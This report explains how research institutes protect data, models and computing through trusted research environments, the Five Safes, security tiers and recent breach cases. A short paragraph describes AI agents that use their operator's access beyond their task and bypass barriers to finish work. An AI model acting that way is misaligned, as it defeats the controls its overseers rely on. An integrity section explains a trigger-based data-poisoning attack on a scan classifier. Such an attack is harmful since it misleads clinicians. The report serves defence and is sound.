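# Secure environments for AI development at research institutes

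## What research institutes protect, and from whom

A secure environment is a computing setting, with its rules and staff, in which people can work on sensitive material without losing, altering or misusing it. The hardware is often ordinary and may be in a university's own machine room or belong to a commercial cloud provider. A researcher may see only a desktop in a browser window, with no way to copy a file to a laptop. The security comes from the controls around the hardware, which determine which networks the machines can reach, who may log in, what each person may bring in or take out, and who checks.

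Statistical offices and health services built secure environments for outside researchers before AI models became a main reason to want one. *Design choices for productive, secure, data-intensive research at scale in the cloud* (Arenas, Atkins and colleagues, 2019), a paper largely from Britain's Alan Turing Institute, lists examples at the Office for National Statistics, at NHS Scotland and at national data centres in Germany and France. Those environments protect data, but an institute that develops or tests AI also has to protect the models. In January 2026 the UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026) asked industry and universities how to do that, and listed the attacks to guard against: theft of models, exposure of the data they process, tampering or disruption, and damage by autonomous AI agents.

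### Training and weights

A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a set of numbers, its weights. For example, a hospital could predict the length of a patient's stay from the patient's age with the formula days = w × age + b, where w and b are the weights. To find the weights, a training program starts from arbitrary values, compares the formula's predictions with the recorded stays of past patients, adjusts both weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats until the error stops falling. A large language model is trained in the same basic way, but on text and with billions of weights.

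Training uses data, code and a great deal of computing time to produce a file of numbers, the model's weights. Anyone who copies this file can run the model on their own machines without paying for the training and without the owner's filters and logs. The file is therefore the main target for theft, unless the developer publishes it, as developers of open-weight models do.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

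Security specialists sort losses by which of three properties has failed.

Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read the material. The clearest example of a breach in AI is the theft of model weights. The thief takes a copy, so nothing looks missing, and the owner cannot recall the stolen copy.

Integrity means that nobody has changed the data, the model or the machine without authorization. Suppose an intruder gains write access to the training data for a hospital model that detects disease in chest scans. The intruder adds a few hundred scans of diseased lungs, each labelled "healthy" and marked with a small grey square in one corner. After training, the model may classify ordinary scans as accurately as before but label any scan with the square as healthy. This attack is called data poisoning, and accuracy tests on scans without the square will not reveal it.

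Availability means that the people entitled to use something can reach it when they need it. It is usually lost to ransomware, malicious software that encrypts files so that criminals can demand payment for the key. On a computing cluster, a group of computers that work as one, ransomware can halt every training run at once. Vanderbilt University's emergency notice *Nov. 9* (2026) asked everyone at the Nashville university to shut down their university devices and leave the Wi-Fi. Hindustan Times' *Vanderbilt University tells students to disconnect devices* reported that one researcher had to fall back on personal backups when work stored at the university became unreachable. IBTimes UK's *Cyberattacks and Outages in November* reported that the university's shared file stores were still off eight days after the notice, and that the university expected the repair to take weeks.

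Protecting one security property can weaken another. In late May 2026, intruders got into parts of Lengau, South Africa's flagship research supercomputer, and its operators took the machine offline. When The Citizen's *Cybersecurity breach forces SA's supercomputer offline* (2026) appeared in early June, the operators had found no evidence that research data had leaked, but many researchers had lost access to the computing and to their own stored data. The operators had chosen confidentiality over availability, which was probably the right decision.

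### What an institute holds

Institutes usually protect personal data first, including patient records, scans, genetic sequences and survey answers. Law and contracts govern this data, and Arenas and colleagues add a less formal constraint called social licence. People let researchers use their data only while they trust them, and one institute's failure can damage trust in others. The April 2026 breach at UK Biobank, a large British health study, put that trust at risk.

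Institutes mostly work with de-identified data, meaning records about individuals without names and other direct identifiers. But Arenas and colleagues point out that a name can remain in a doctor's free-text note or in the pixels of a scan. Two datasets that seem harmless separately may also identify someone once a researcher joins them. Even a single record without a name can identify someone if it includes a rare disease, a village and a year of birth.

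Commercial partners share their own data, such as designs and test results, and expect the institute to return it without letting competitors see it. The institute also has its own models and code to protect, much of it unfinished. Theft can happen before a product is finished. Rockwell Clancy, a research scientist at Virginia Tech, warns that it can occur during data collection, while partners in different countries build a model together, or in routine conversations about a project's progress.

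Companies have lent a few institutes unreleased models for testing, and these are more sensitive. A leak would harm the company that lent the model and would probably end the lending.

Computing time is an asset too. Fugaku, Japan's most powerful supercomputer, costs about 14 billion yen (some $88 million) to run in the 2026 financial year, according to 凤凰网's *日本顶级超算"富岳"遭入侵，4597人信息或遭泄露* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on Nikkei Asia. That is roughly $240,000 a day. Free computing power gives intruders a motive to break in even if the data doesn't interest them.

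Institutes also protect credentials, the passwords and digital keys people use to prove who they are. Credentials have little value in themselves, but they give access to everything else.

### Who and what can cause a loss

Criminals are the most visible threat. Ransomware gangs often steal files as well as locking them, so that they can threaten to publish the files even if the victim restores them. *Ransomware Attacks Targeting Universities on the Rise* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the research firm Comparitech found a surge of attacks on higher education in the first half of 2026 and traced it to the emergence of one gang, The Gentlemen. Another gang hit the medical college of the University of Illinois Chicago. In *College of Medicine systems compromised*, a letter to the university, Benedetti, Riley and Mookencherry confirmed that the intruders had taken data but could not yet tell whether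 it included research. The gang claimed to have taken 344 gigabytes, according to *University of Illinois Chicago affected by ransomware attack on medical school* (Greig, 2026). The university's admission is better evidence than the gang's figure, because gangs have reason to exaggerate.

A foreign intelligence service gains most from a theft that nobody notices, whereas an extortion gang has to announce itself to get paid. Intelligence services are interested in research institutes because AI research and the computers it runs on have military and industrial value. Xinhua's *Unauthorized access detected on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer* (2026) describes Fugaku as a foundation for developing industrial and military technologies.

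An insider might sell patient data or take a model to their next job. Defenses at the edge of the network do not prevent this, because an insider already has a valid login.

Colleagues also cause losses without meaning any harm. Some losses are accidental, such as when someone sends an email to the wrong address. Arenas and colleagues also single out the workaround breach, in which a well-meaning researcher evades a security measure to get work done, for example by copying a dataset to a personal device. They expect this most where security measures seem pointless to researchers who have the technical skill to get round them. Both conditions are common in AI research.

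AI agents are the newest source of risk. An agent is a model with tools that let it run commands, open files or send requests without a person approving each step. It can use whatever access its operator has given it to act beyond its task. An agent that bypasses a barrier to finish its assignment is more like a hurried colleague than a thief, but it works faster and at any hour.

### The break-in at RIKEN, November 2026

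RIKEN, the Japanese national research institute that operates the Fugaku supercomputer, announced on 16 November 2026 that intruders had entered Fugaku's operating system. They got in through a public website that showed the machine's current status. Jiji Press' *利用者の個人情報流出か＝理研、スパコン「富岳」など* gives RIKEN's chronology. The intruders used the site as a foothold between 10 and 13 November. A maintenance contractor noticed suspicious traffic on the 12th, and RIKEN confirmed the break-in on the afternoon of the 13th. At 4:30 the next morning, RIKEN stopped the machine and cut off outside access. Personal details of 4,597 registered users may have leaked. Tom's Hardware's *Japan's most powerful supercomputer may have been hacked* reports that 375 of them are users of Rikyu, RIKEN's AI supercomputer.

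After the intrusion into its Fugaku supercomputer, RIKEN first said it had no concrete sign that research results had been taken. By 20 November it had confirmed that the intruder took some users' files and credentials, according to the Japanese news site マイナビニュース's *スパコン速度、中国「霊晟」が連覇 理研「富岳」不正アクセス被害* (2026). It had not set a restart date and had identified the intruder only as a third party.

The stolen credentials also put other institutions at risk. Research computers often check a user's identity with a pair of matching files called keys. The public key is stored on the machine the researcher wants to use. The private key stays with the researcher, whose computer uses it to prove their identity. Anyone who copies the private key can log in as the researcher, unless the file is encrypted with a passphrase. According to the Russian trade site ServerNews' *Из систем суперкомпьютера Fugaku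 украдены сотни закрытых ключей*, the intruders took 430 private keys from Fugaku, including some for supercomputers and cloud services elsewhere, and 233 of the 430 had no passphrase. The intruders had already tried some of the stolen credentials on outside systems.

Users had presumably left the keys on Fugaku so they could move directly from one machine to another. 凤凰网 reports that Kyoto University, which has its own supercomputer, turned on multi-factor authentication the day the news broke. This requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, so a copied key alone is no longer enough to log in.

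It is still unclear how the intruders got from a status page to the servers behind it. Katsunari Yoshioka, a professor at Yokohama National University, asked whether RIKEN had properly separated its important internal systems from those open to the internet, and whether it had set access rights correctly. His question concerns least privilege, the rule that each person or program gets only the access its task needs. A status page needs only a few figures, so under least privilege a machine inside the network would send them out, and the web server that displays them would have no route back in. An intruder who took over the web server would then get only the statistics on the page.

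### How an institute differs from a company

A company that builds AI can, in principle, employ a fixed staff, issue every laptop and tell outsiders nothing. Few institutes can do any of this. Students and visiting researchers arrive and leave all year, often with their own devices, and somebody has to remember to close each account when its user leaves. The large machines serve many organisations. Lengau's users come from universities, government departments and research institutions across South Africa, so its operators cannot manage all of them as employees.

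The need for money pushes institutes to be more open. With government support stagnating, Japanese universities and institutes have looked for outside funding, partly by working with companies. RIKEN had been making Fugaku easier for outsiders to use, with support for data exchange over the network. 凤凰网 notes that this also raised the risk of attack. RIKEN concedes that it spends little on security compared with electricity and other operating costs.

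Grants tend to be short and to pay for projects, not for upkeep such as replacing an old login server. Age alone can leave a system open to intruders. South Africa's science minister told parliament that weaknesses in an ageing system had caused the Lengau breach, and that the original vendors no longer fully supported some of its parts (Mzekandaba, 2026, *Cause of breach on SA's supercomputer revealed*). The machine had been in service for almost ten years.

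Arenas and colleagues base their design on two further differences between institutes and companies. Institutes have to publish their research and be open about the data they hold, so an attacker can read what data is there, and any defence that depends on hiding this fails. Academic staff are also used to deciding for themselves how they work, so an institute cannot assume that they will all follow its policy. From this, Arenas and colleagues conclude that an institute is morally responsible even for breaches by researchers who were told to use the secure environment and chose not to, which is an unusually demanding standard. An awkward environment is therefore a security risk, because people will work somewhere else. Companies also have contractors and impatient staff, so the difference is one of degree, but it is large enough to change the design.

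### What crosses the boundary

If neither secrecy nor obedience is reliable, security depends largely on controlling what enters and leaves. Ingress, the movement of data, software or models into a secure environment, and egress, their movement out, both carry risk. A hospital's dataset has to arrive complete, by a channel that outsiders cannot read. A free software package may contain malicious code. A table of results that leaves the environment can expose a patient if one of its cells describes a single person.

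An environment that let nothing in or out would be very safe but useless for research, so someone has to decide what may pass and how closely to check it. Arenas and colleagues acknowledge that people can circumvent almost any measure and that almost every improvement in security reduces usability or speed. They also consider excessive protection a danger. When data is subject to cumbersome rules it does not need, some researchers decline to join the project, and others copy the data out.

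## Trusted research environments and how a project runs in one

Hospitals and statistical offices traditionally approved a request for each project, prepared a file and sent it to the researchers, who analysed it on their own machines. HDR UK's *Trusted Research Environments* (2020), a white paper from Britain's national institute for health data science, calls this the "data release" model. After sending the file, the organisation cannot see who opens it or get it back.

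A trusted research environment (TRE) is a secure environment where approved researchers analyse sensitive data they may not take away. The data stay on machines controlled by the organisation responsible for them (the custodian) or by someone acting for it. Researchers usually log in from their own desks. They can take out results such as tables and charts, but only after an output check, in which staff review everything a researcher wants to remove. Some organisations call a TRE a data safe haven. Another name, "secure data environment", was already in use for English health records by 2022, when DARE UK's *Paving the way for a coordinated national infrastructure for sensitive data research* (2022) set out plans to link TREs across the UK.

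Keeping the data in place can improve the science as well as the security. A custodian that sends data out has to remove most of the risk beforehand, for example by replacing the exact date of each scan with a year, which may make it impossible to study how fast a disease progresses. Inside a TRE the dates can stay, because other controls protect them. HDR UK makes this argument but doesn't claim that data release is always less secure. It also reports a warning from its consultation that researchers might get less done in a TRE.

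### The Five Safes

TREs usually describe their controls with the Five Safes, a framework from the UK Office for National Statistics (ONS). *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework* (Green and Ritchie, 2023) traces it to the start of 2003, when the ONS board considered a proposal to let academics analyse confidential records under controlled conditions. The proposal divided the problem into projects, people, settings and outputs. By 2008 the framework also covered data, and in the early 2010s a New Zealand researcher suggested the current name. The framework first described the ONS's Virtual Microdata Laboratory, according to the Bennett Institute's *The ‘Five Safes’ Framework and applying it to OpenSAFELY* (2023).

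Under "safe projects", the custodian considers whether the use is lawful and ethical, who benefits, and what happens to the data when the project ends. "Safe people" covers whether the researchers have the necessary skills and training and are likely to follow procedures. "Safe settings" covers the rooms and computers, including whether anyone would notice a mistake. "Safe data" concerns whether the data contains only as much detail as the project needs. "Safe outputs" covers the risk that published results reveal something about an individual.

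The word "safe" suggests a pass or a fail, but Green and Ritchie treat each heading as a scale. A custodian can loosen one control if the others are tight enough. They illustrate this with three ways of providing the same dataset:

| Control | Open data | Licensed download | Controlled use, as in a TRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | None | Online application | Application with human review |
| People | None | Licence | Compulsory training |
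| Settings | None | Online guidance | Isolated environment |
| Outputs | None | None | Manual review of every output |
| Data | Full anonymisation | Reduced detail, such as little geography | Removal of direct identifiers only |

The Five Safes therefore apply to any way of sharing data, and an organisation can use them without running a TRE.

### A project from application to closure

Suppose a university team wants to train a model to detect early lung scarring, using 40,000 chest scans from a hospital's archive. The project is invented, but the controls it is subject to are common in TREs.

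The team first applies to the hospital, which is the custodian. The application states the team's question, its funders, the scans it needs, the software it will use and its plans for the data afterwards. Reviewers judge whether the project serves the public, to prevent uses that patients would not accept, such as helping an insurer to set premiums. At the SAIL Databank in Wales, members of the public sit on the independent panel that makes this judgement, according to the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit that studies how institutions share data. Reviewers also refuse data that the project doesn't need, such as the home postcodes this team requested for a model that reads scans. HDR UK expects custodians to list approved projects in a public register, so that patients can find out who is using their data.

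Next, each team member needs individual approval. All four take a course on handling confidential data, pass a test, declare any conflicts of interest and sign an agreement. The training prevents careless mistakes, and the agreement gives the TRE grounds to bar someone who breaks the rules. HDR UK recommends that researchers log in through their own university's account, with a second proof of identity. When someone leaves and the university closes the account, they lose access to the TRE too.

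The hospital's staff load the scans. They delete names, replace each hospital number with a code made for this project, and check the images for text. Replacing the numbers with codes, called pseudonymisation, keeps scans of the same patient together without showing who the patient is. Anyone with the list that links codes to patients could reverse it, so the hospital keeps the list outside the TRE. Staff also compare each file's checksum, a short string calculated from its contents, before and after the transfer. A mismatch means the file was damaged or altered. The researchers cannot load files themselves, because one of them could bring in a second dataset and match it against the scans to identify patients.

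The team works through a remote desktop, which shows the live screen of a computer running inside the TRE. Staff have turned off copying, printing and file transfer to the researchers' own machines, so a stolen laptop would have no scans on it.

In *Not fit for Purpose*, Culnane, Rubinstein and Watts (2020) point out that a remote desktop user can record the screen and use software to extract data from the pictures. They conclude that a remote environment is secure only if its users choose to respect it, although they accept that such an attack would be costly and risky. The danger also depends on the data, since recording a few hundred lines of diagnoses would take minutes, while recording 40,000 scans, each made up of many image slices, would take a very long time.

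The remote computer is on an isolated network, with no route to the internet or to other projects. A malicious software package therefore can't send the scans out, and a researcher can't paste a radiologist's report into a public chatbot. The isolation also slows the work, because the team has to ask staff to bring in any additional software library it needs.

Training on scans also takes graphics processors, chips that do many calculations at once, and a TRE built for statisticians may have few of them. TEHDAS2 is a joint project in which European countries are preparing for new EU rules on health data. Its *Guideline on how to use data in a secure processing environment* (2025) tells applicants to justify their choice of environment, which has to suit the analysis. Checking the hardware early prevents a project from stalling halfway, when the team would be most tempted to copy the scans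 to a faster machine. But participants at a European workshop said it was difficult to determine in advance how much computing power or which data an AI project would need, according to the Dutch trade report *EHDS gaat van Europese regels naar uitvoering in de praktijk*. Projects usually have to share the processors, so the TRE assigns each processor to one project at a time and clears its memory before the next project starts. Otherwise, one team's program might read scans left behind by another's.

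Once the model works, the team asks to export a table of its accuracy by age and diagnosis, two charts and the model's weights. A checker from outside the team reviews the files and finds that one row of the table describes a single patient, a woman over 90 with a rare disease. A neighbour who read that row in a published paper could have worked out what she had, so the checker asks the team to merge it with another row. The checker can then release the table and charts. The weights are harder to check, because a model can retain particular training records and nobody can tell by looking at the weights whether this one has.

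When the project's approval ends, staff close the workspace, remove the team's access and delete the working copy of the scans. They keep the logs in case someone later has to investigate. Health-RI's *Vereisten van beveilige verwerkingsomgevingen*, a Dutch list of requirements, includes a mechanism for shutting the environment down when the permit expires. Closure prevents a buildup of old workspaces that contain patient data and have unmonitored logins. It also makes the result harder to verify. A group that doubts the team's accuracy figures and wants to repeat the training has to apply to the hospital and go through the same approvals, and the hospital may not be able to assemble the same 40,000 scans.

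### What counts as a TRE

Under a data download contract, researchers receive a copy of the data and promise to protect it. The custodian can inspect their facilities beforehand and audit them later, as NHS Digital did with the health data it supplied in England. An audit may reveal a breach, but it does not retrieve the copies. Researchers can use their own computers and software, which matters a lot in AI work.

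A physical safe room is an older form of controlled access, in which the researcher travels to a guarded room and works on a computer with no outside connection. Culnane and colleagues consider this much stronger than remote access, because a determined thief can take out roughly what they can remember, but also costly and impossible to scale. A safe room whose staff check all outputs is a TRE. Remote TREs give up part of the safe room's protection so that people in other cities can use the data.

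In federated analysis, data holders keep their own records and the code is sent to each of them. Suppose three hospitals want the average length of stay across all their patients. Each hospital runs the code on its own records and reports its totals. Hospital A reports 4,000 days for 1,000 patients, hospital B 9,000 days for 1,500, and hospital C 2,000 days for 500. A coordinator adds up the totals and divides 15,000 days by 3,000 patients to get an average of five days, without seeing any patient's record.

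Hospitals can train a model in a similar way, known as federated learning. The coordinator sends all three the same starting weights. Each hospital trains the model on its own patients for a while and returns its adjusted weights, and the coordinator averages them in proportion to the number of patients:

w = (1/3)w_A + (1/2)w_B + (1/6)w_C

The coordinator sends the new weights w back to the hospitals, and they repeat the process until the model stops improving. The records never leave the hospitals, but the weights the hospitals send are computed from those records and can reveal information about them. A total can also reveal a patient's data if it covers only that patient. Each hospital therefore still has to control which code runs and check what it sends out, so in practice federated analysis needs something like a TRE at every site. *Technical specification for Health Data Access Bodies*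 (Lehväslaiho, Lodenius and colleagues, 2026), a TEHDAS2 document, calls federated computing an active research area and offers only tentative requirements for it.

Synthetic data are artificial records that resemble real ones. A program learns patterns from the real records, such as how age relates to length of hospital stay, and then generates new records that fit those patterns. A team can use them to write and debug its code while it waits for access to the real data. But the synthetic records contain only the patterns that the program captured. If a drug lengthens hospital stays only for patients with kidney disease and the program missed this, no analysis of the synthetic data will find it. A program that follows the real records too closely may reproduce an actual patient's record. Custodians therefore have to check synthetic data before release, as they would any other output.

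A TRE differs from a trusted execution environment, which is a protected area inside a processor that shields data from the people who run the computer and belongs to the field of confidential computing. A TRE mainly guards against the people who analyse the data. An institute can put one inside the other.

A platform is harder to classify if it keeps its data on a locked server and admits only trained and approved researchers, but lets them download their results without a check. Its operator might well call it a TRE. Four of the Five Safes are in place, and Green and Ritchie allow for a missing control if the arrangement as a whole is still appropriate.

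A platform that lets researchers download "results" unchecked is not a trusted research environment (TRE), because a researcher can save the entire patient table as results.csv and download it. The rule against taking data away then depends on the researcher's promise, as it does with a download contract. *A multi-language toolkit for the semi-automated checking of research outputs* (2022) supports this reading. In its description of the Five Safes, data enter and leave a safe setting only through approved channels, and safe outputs are ones that someone has screened and approved. The check can be automated. A platform on which software blocks risky files and refers doubtful ones to staff could still be a TRE, if the software works. So could one that returns only totals above a minimum size and has no download button.

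### A checklist without a measure of risk

Culnane and colleagues object to the Five Safes framework itself, because an organisation can go through all five headings and declare its data safe without estimating how likely it is that someone will identify a patient. They contrast this with cryptography, where specialists rate a key as secure up to a certain date against an attacker of a certain strength. The framework also gives no preference to methods with a proven guarantee, such as differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can change what an analysis reveals. The risk also changes over time, since data that were hard to trace to a patient on the day of approval may become easy to trace when someone publishes another dataset that can be joined to them.

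Culnane and colleagues' best argument is against the idea that strength under one heading of the Five Safes can make up for weakness under another. Suppose an institute admits a researcher it has barely vetted and compensates with a stricter remote desktop. The desktop protects the data only if the user doesn't record the screen, so the poor vetting weakens the desktop as well. They compare the Five Safes to a house of cards, in which one failure can bring down the rest.

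Green and Ritchie reply that their critics misrepresent the Five Safes, because "safe" was never an absolute standard in the framework. They are not neutral, since Ritchie co-wrote its most cited description. They concede that organisations can reduce the framework to box-ticking, but they blame the way organisations apply it. They mention a UK government body that declares itself "Five Safes compliant", a phrase they consider meaningless.

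They also defend the lack of a number. To calculate the risk that someone identifies a patient, an analyst has to assume what the attacker wants, what they already know, how much time they have and which other datasets they can get. Software will then report a risk to many decimal places, but the figure is only as good as those guesses. The controls also affect one another, which Green and Ritchie express as

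safe use = f(people | setting, setting | people)

where the bar means "given". A trained researcher makes more mistakes on a confusing system, and a well-designed system protects less if its users don't understand it. Nobody knows the form of the function f, so nobody can calculate how much extra training would offset a weaker computer system.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Both think the headings depend on one another, which is why Green and Ritchie tell custodians to consider them together. *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context* (2025) attributes much of the confusion to earlier writers who mixed the framework's theory of disclosure risk with their own judgments. Green and Ritchie are probably right that a single risk score would be falsely precise. But they don't answer the practical complaint that two institutes can describe themselves in the same five terms when one is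 far weaker, and an outsider can't tell which. To tell them apart, someone has to set specific requirements and inspect each institute against them, as certification schemes do.

### Current use, and the European rules

TREs are now the normal way to access confidential public data in Britain and are common elsewhere. Green and Ritchie reported in 2023 that all the general-purpose research data centres for health and social science run by the UK's government and universities used the Five Safes framework to describe their governance. The national statistical offices of Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Mexico and Norway did the same, as did Germany's central bank. France's secure data centre had adopted the framework to make its existing rules easier to compare with other countries'. These facilities serve statistics and social research as well as health, and few of their founders planned for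 AI training.

The European Union has written the idea into law. Its regulation on the European Health Data Space, in force since March 2025, covers the reuse of health records for research and other purposes. Each member state will have a health data access body that decides on applications. It may give permit holders access to the data only through a "secure processing environment".

This is effectively a TRE under another name. Only people named in the permit may enter, each with their own login, and they can reach only the data that the permit covers. The environment must keep access logs for at least a year and undergo regular audits, including by outsiders. Before any download, the access body must check that the files contain no personal data.

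The main difference is that British TREs grew out of practice and vary from one custodian to another, whereas the regulation sets common duties and deadlines. An access body has three months to decide on a complete application and can take three more if the case is complex. After it receives the data from the hospital or other holder, it normally has two months to make them available. A permit can last up to ten years and be extended once by up to ten more. The access body must delete the data from the environment within six months of the permit's expiry, but it may keep the formula that produced the dataset if the researcher asks. This would make it easier to repeat the lung study if the hospital still had the original scans.

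The rules on research use do not bind research institutes until 26 March 2029, or March 2031 for some kinds of data. The European Commission has until 26 March 2027 to set the technical and security requirements for the environments. Europalov's *(Under forberedelse) Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) …/… om HealthData@EU* (2026) records that the Commission published a separate draft on 1 September 2026 for HealthData@EU, the network that will connect the national bodies, and took comments until 29 September. The Commission planned to adopt that text by the end of 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026).

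In the meantime, institutes have only guidance. Lehväslaiho and colleagues' specification of February 2026 is not legally binding. On 5 November the Spanish and Greek data protection authorities published a guide for people who design and run these environments. OKdiario's *La AEPD publica una guía para investigar con datos de salud* reports that the guide tells operators to keep effective control even when they use outside suppliers. An institute that rents its TRE from a cloud company would have to show that the institute, not the company, decides who gets access.

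The regulation permits training and testing algorithms, as Mondaq's *EHDS Regulation* explains, so the lung team could apply for scans under it. But the team may download only non-personal data, and whether weights trained on patients' scans count as non-personal depends on how much they reveal about the patients. According to ICT&health's report on the workshop, Europe still has to settle the conditions under which models may leave a secure environment.

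## Matching controls to sensitivity: tiers, standards and audits

The Five Safes give a custodian a list of controls to consider but don't specify how strict each one should be. If an institute applied one strict setting to every project, a team counting words in old newspapers would face the same checks as a team reading psychiatric records. In their 2019 design paper, Arenas and colleagues proposed five levels of strictness, called tiers, each with its own set of controls.

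### The five tiers

Tier 0 is for projects that use public information and whose results could also be public. Tier 1 is for material that the team intends to publish, or could publish without harm, but keeps private for now to stay ahead of rivals. Anonymised personal data can go into Tier 1 only if the people classifying it are absolutely confident that nobody could trace it to an individual.

Tier 2 covers pseudonymised or synthetic data when the classifiers are highly confident, but not certain, that it cannot be traced. It also covers confidential business information whose disclosure would do little damage. The main dangers come from inside the project, either through a workaround breach or a mistaken belief that the data is anonymous.

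Tier 3 covers personal data, pseudonymised data in which the classifiers have only weak confidence, and commercially, legally or politically sensitive information. At this tier, an institute has to expect break-in attempts by campaign groups, investigative journalists, competent lone hackers and most criminals.

Tier 4 is for data whose disclosure could seriously threaten someone's safety, health or security, and for material that a foreign state or a major criminal group would target. Such attackers may place someone on the project team. The tiers depend on the likely attacker as well as the data, as do the security levels that the American research organisation RAND drew up for model weights.

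Arenas and colleagues recommend these controls:

| Control | Tiers 0 and 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data coming in | Project lead and data provider agree the tier | An independent referee must agree too | As Tier 2 | As Tier 2, after all parties reconsider the project |
| Data going out | Project lead and data provider agree the tier of the output | Referee also inspects the output and the code behind it | As Tier 2 | As Tier 2 |
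| Software | Anything from the internet | Internal copy of public package libraries; project lead approves the rest | Internal copy of listed packages only; referee also approves the rest | As Tier 3 |
| User access | From any network | From the institution's network | From a restricted network; data provider approves each new member | As Tier 3 |
| Devices | Any, including personal laptops | Any | Only devices on which the user is not an administrator | As Tier 3 |
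| Workspace: internet | Open | None | None | None |
| Workspace: copying text out | Allowed with permission | Forbidden by rule, not blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Room | Anywhere | Anywhere | Controlled entry, screens hidden from outsiders | Devices locked to desks, no phones |

Controls tighten most between Tier 2 and Tier 3. A Tier 2 researcher can work on their own laptop in the library and install almost any public package, while a Tier 3 researcher needs a managed computer, a controlled room and packages from an approved list. Arenas and colleagues consider this the most important boundary in the scheme, for both productivity and risk.

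The Turing has since tightened some of the settings and loosened others. According to its *Built-in technical controls*, its environments now block copy-and-paste at Tier 2 as well. Under the 2019 design, a managed laptop lost its access to Tier 3 when it left the office, but a researcher's home can now count as a suitable room for Tier 3 if they take enough care that family members can't see the screen. This makes Tier 3 far easier to use and relies on the researcher to follow the rule.

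### Why the tier belongs to a stage of work

Sensitivity depends on what a team does with the data, so Arenas and colleagues reject the simpler approach of giving each dataset a tier. They imagine a project that analyses social media posts to find people who may have an undiagnosed neurological condition. The posts are public, but the resulting list of names is health information about people who don't know it exists.

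They therefore classify the "work package", which is a stage of a project together with its datasets, planned analysis, tools and expected results. A project that starts with names in its data and later removes them has at least two work packages, usually at different tiers. If the team changes its analysis or adds a dataset, it has a new work package and must classify it.

The data provider first uploads the data to a Tier 3 environment, even if everyone expects a lower tier, so that the project lead can look at it before judging its tier. If anyone suspects Tier 4, the parties stop and reconsider before uploading anything. Otherwise, the project lead and the provider's representative separately work through a flowchart of questions, then compare answers. Analysis can't begin until they agree. If they can't agree, Arenas and colleagues advise the lead to think hard about dropping the project,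 and to apply the highest tier anyone proposed if it goes ahead.

For Tier 2 and above, a referee classifies the work alongside the data provider and the researchers, because both have lopsided incentives. A data provider loses little if the tier is too high and can blame slow results on the researchers. Researchers lose time if the tier is too high and carry less of the risk if it is too low. The referee should have no immediate interest in the project's results but may work at the same institute. The role is unpaid, like peer review for a journal, and Arenas and colleagues concede that this could be hard to establish as a norm. A referee from the same institute may also be reluctant to tell a colleague that their project needs another month of approvals.

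### Two Tier 2 datasets that make a Tier 3 project

Suppose a university team wants to train a model that predicts asthma attacks from people's living conditions. A clinic offers pseudonymised records with each patient's age, sex, district and number of attacks. A housing survey offers pseudonymised answers about district, household size, heating type, occupation and rent arrears.

The city has 240,000 adults. The clinic's records have 60 possible ages, 2 sexes and 25 districts, which make 3,000 combinations, with an average of 80 adults in each. Someone who knows a neighbour's age, sex and district still can't tell which of about 80 people a record describes. The survey has 25 districts, 5 household sizes, 4 types of heating and 20 occupations, which make 10,000 combinations, with an average of 24 adults in each. The classifiers could reasonably put either dataset, considered alone, in Tier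 2.

To train the model, the team needs both sets of facts about the same person, so a linking service gives matching records the same code. A linked record has the age, sex and district from the clinic, and the household size, heating and occupation from the survey:

60 × 2 × 25 × 5 × 4 × 20 = 1,200,000 combinations

There are now five times as many combinations as adults. If people were spread across the combinations evenly at random, about four in five would be the only person with theirs. Real people cluster, so the true share would be lower, but a colleague who knew those six ordinary facts about someone could often find their record and read about their asthma and unpaid rent. The classifiers can no longer have strong confidence in the pseudonyms, so the work package moves to Tier 3.

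The clinic and the survey's owner must both agree to that tier, even though neither has changed its data. The team then gets a new environment, and researchers who had been using their own laptops must switch to managed ones. If the survey had included refuges for people fleeing violent partners, a leak could put lives at risk and the project would belong in Tier 4.

The team can also bring the tier down again. Inside the Tier 3 environment, it could drop the exact rent figures and merge the ages into 6 bands, the districts into 5 areas and the occupations into 4 groups, which would leave 4,800 combinations with an average of 50 adults in each. The reduced dataset is a new work package, which the classifiers might accept for Tier 2. They would need the script that produced it, since Arenas and colleagues don't think anyone can properly audit a spreadsheet for this purpose. A model trained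 on the reduced data may miss a pattern limited to one district or one trade.

The trained model also needs a tier. Arenas and colleagues would treat a model trained on personal data as pseudonymised data until an expert has judged whether it could be used to identify anyone. The asthma model would therefore stay inside the secure environment at first, even if the team had planned to publish it.

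The arithmetic helps but doesn't determine the tier. The flowchart's result depends on whether the classifiers' confidence is "absolute", "strong" or "weak", and Arenas and colleagues attach no numbers to these words, so two careful groups could classify the same project differently. The scheme does require classifiers to debate the tier before the work starts, and it leaves a record of who agreed to what.

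### Data Safe Haven: an environment written as code

The Turing turned the scheme into free software called Data Safe Haven, which runs on Microsoft's Azure cloud. (Microsoft Research gave the institute $5 million worth of cloud time, which Arenas and colleagues declare as an interest.) The software builds a separate environment for each project, with its own network, storage and computers. Staff delete the whole environment when the project ends.

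Data Safe Haven uses "infrastructure as code" to build each project's environment, because building each one by hand would take too long and invite mistakes. A system manager writes a configuration file with the project's settings, such as its tier and the network addresses its members may connect from. A program reads the file and instructs the cloud provider to create the machines and firewall rules. Two projects with the same settings therefore start with the same controls, without anyone having to remember to close a particular connection.

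Arenas and colleagues also expected code to make auditing easier. Auditors can read the code that built Data Safe Haven instead of trusting a diagram or inspecting each machine, as they must with a hand-built system. Outsiders can read it too, because the code is public and the design doesn't depend on secrecy.

The public code shows the environment as built, though, and staff may change the running system afterwards. If an administrator opens a firewall port by hand to fix an urgent problem and forgets to close it, the change won't appear in that code. The Alan Turing Institute's *Design* makes each organisation that uses the software responsible for checking that its own copy works as intended. The software comes "as is", with no guarantee that it is secure, according to the institute's *The Turing Data Safe Haven*.

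The project is still active. Its version list on Read the Docs shows version 5.7.1 in February 2026 and an update to the development pages in late May. Under the Alan Turing Institute's *Determine security tier*, project teams choose among three configurations, Tiers 1 to 3. For the least sensitive work, the institute generally prefers ordinary cloud services and sensible precautions.

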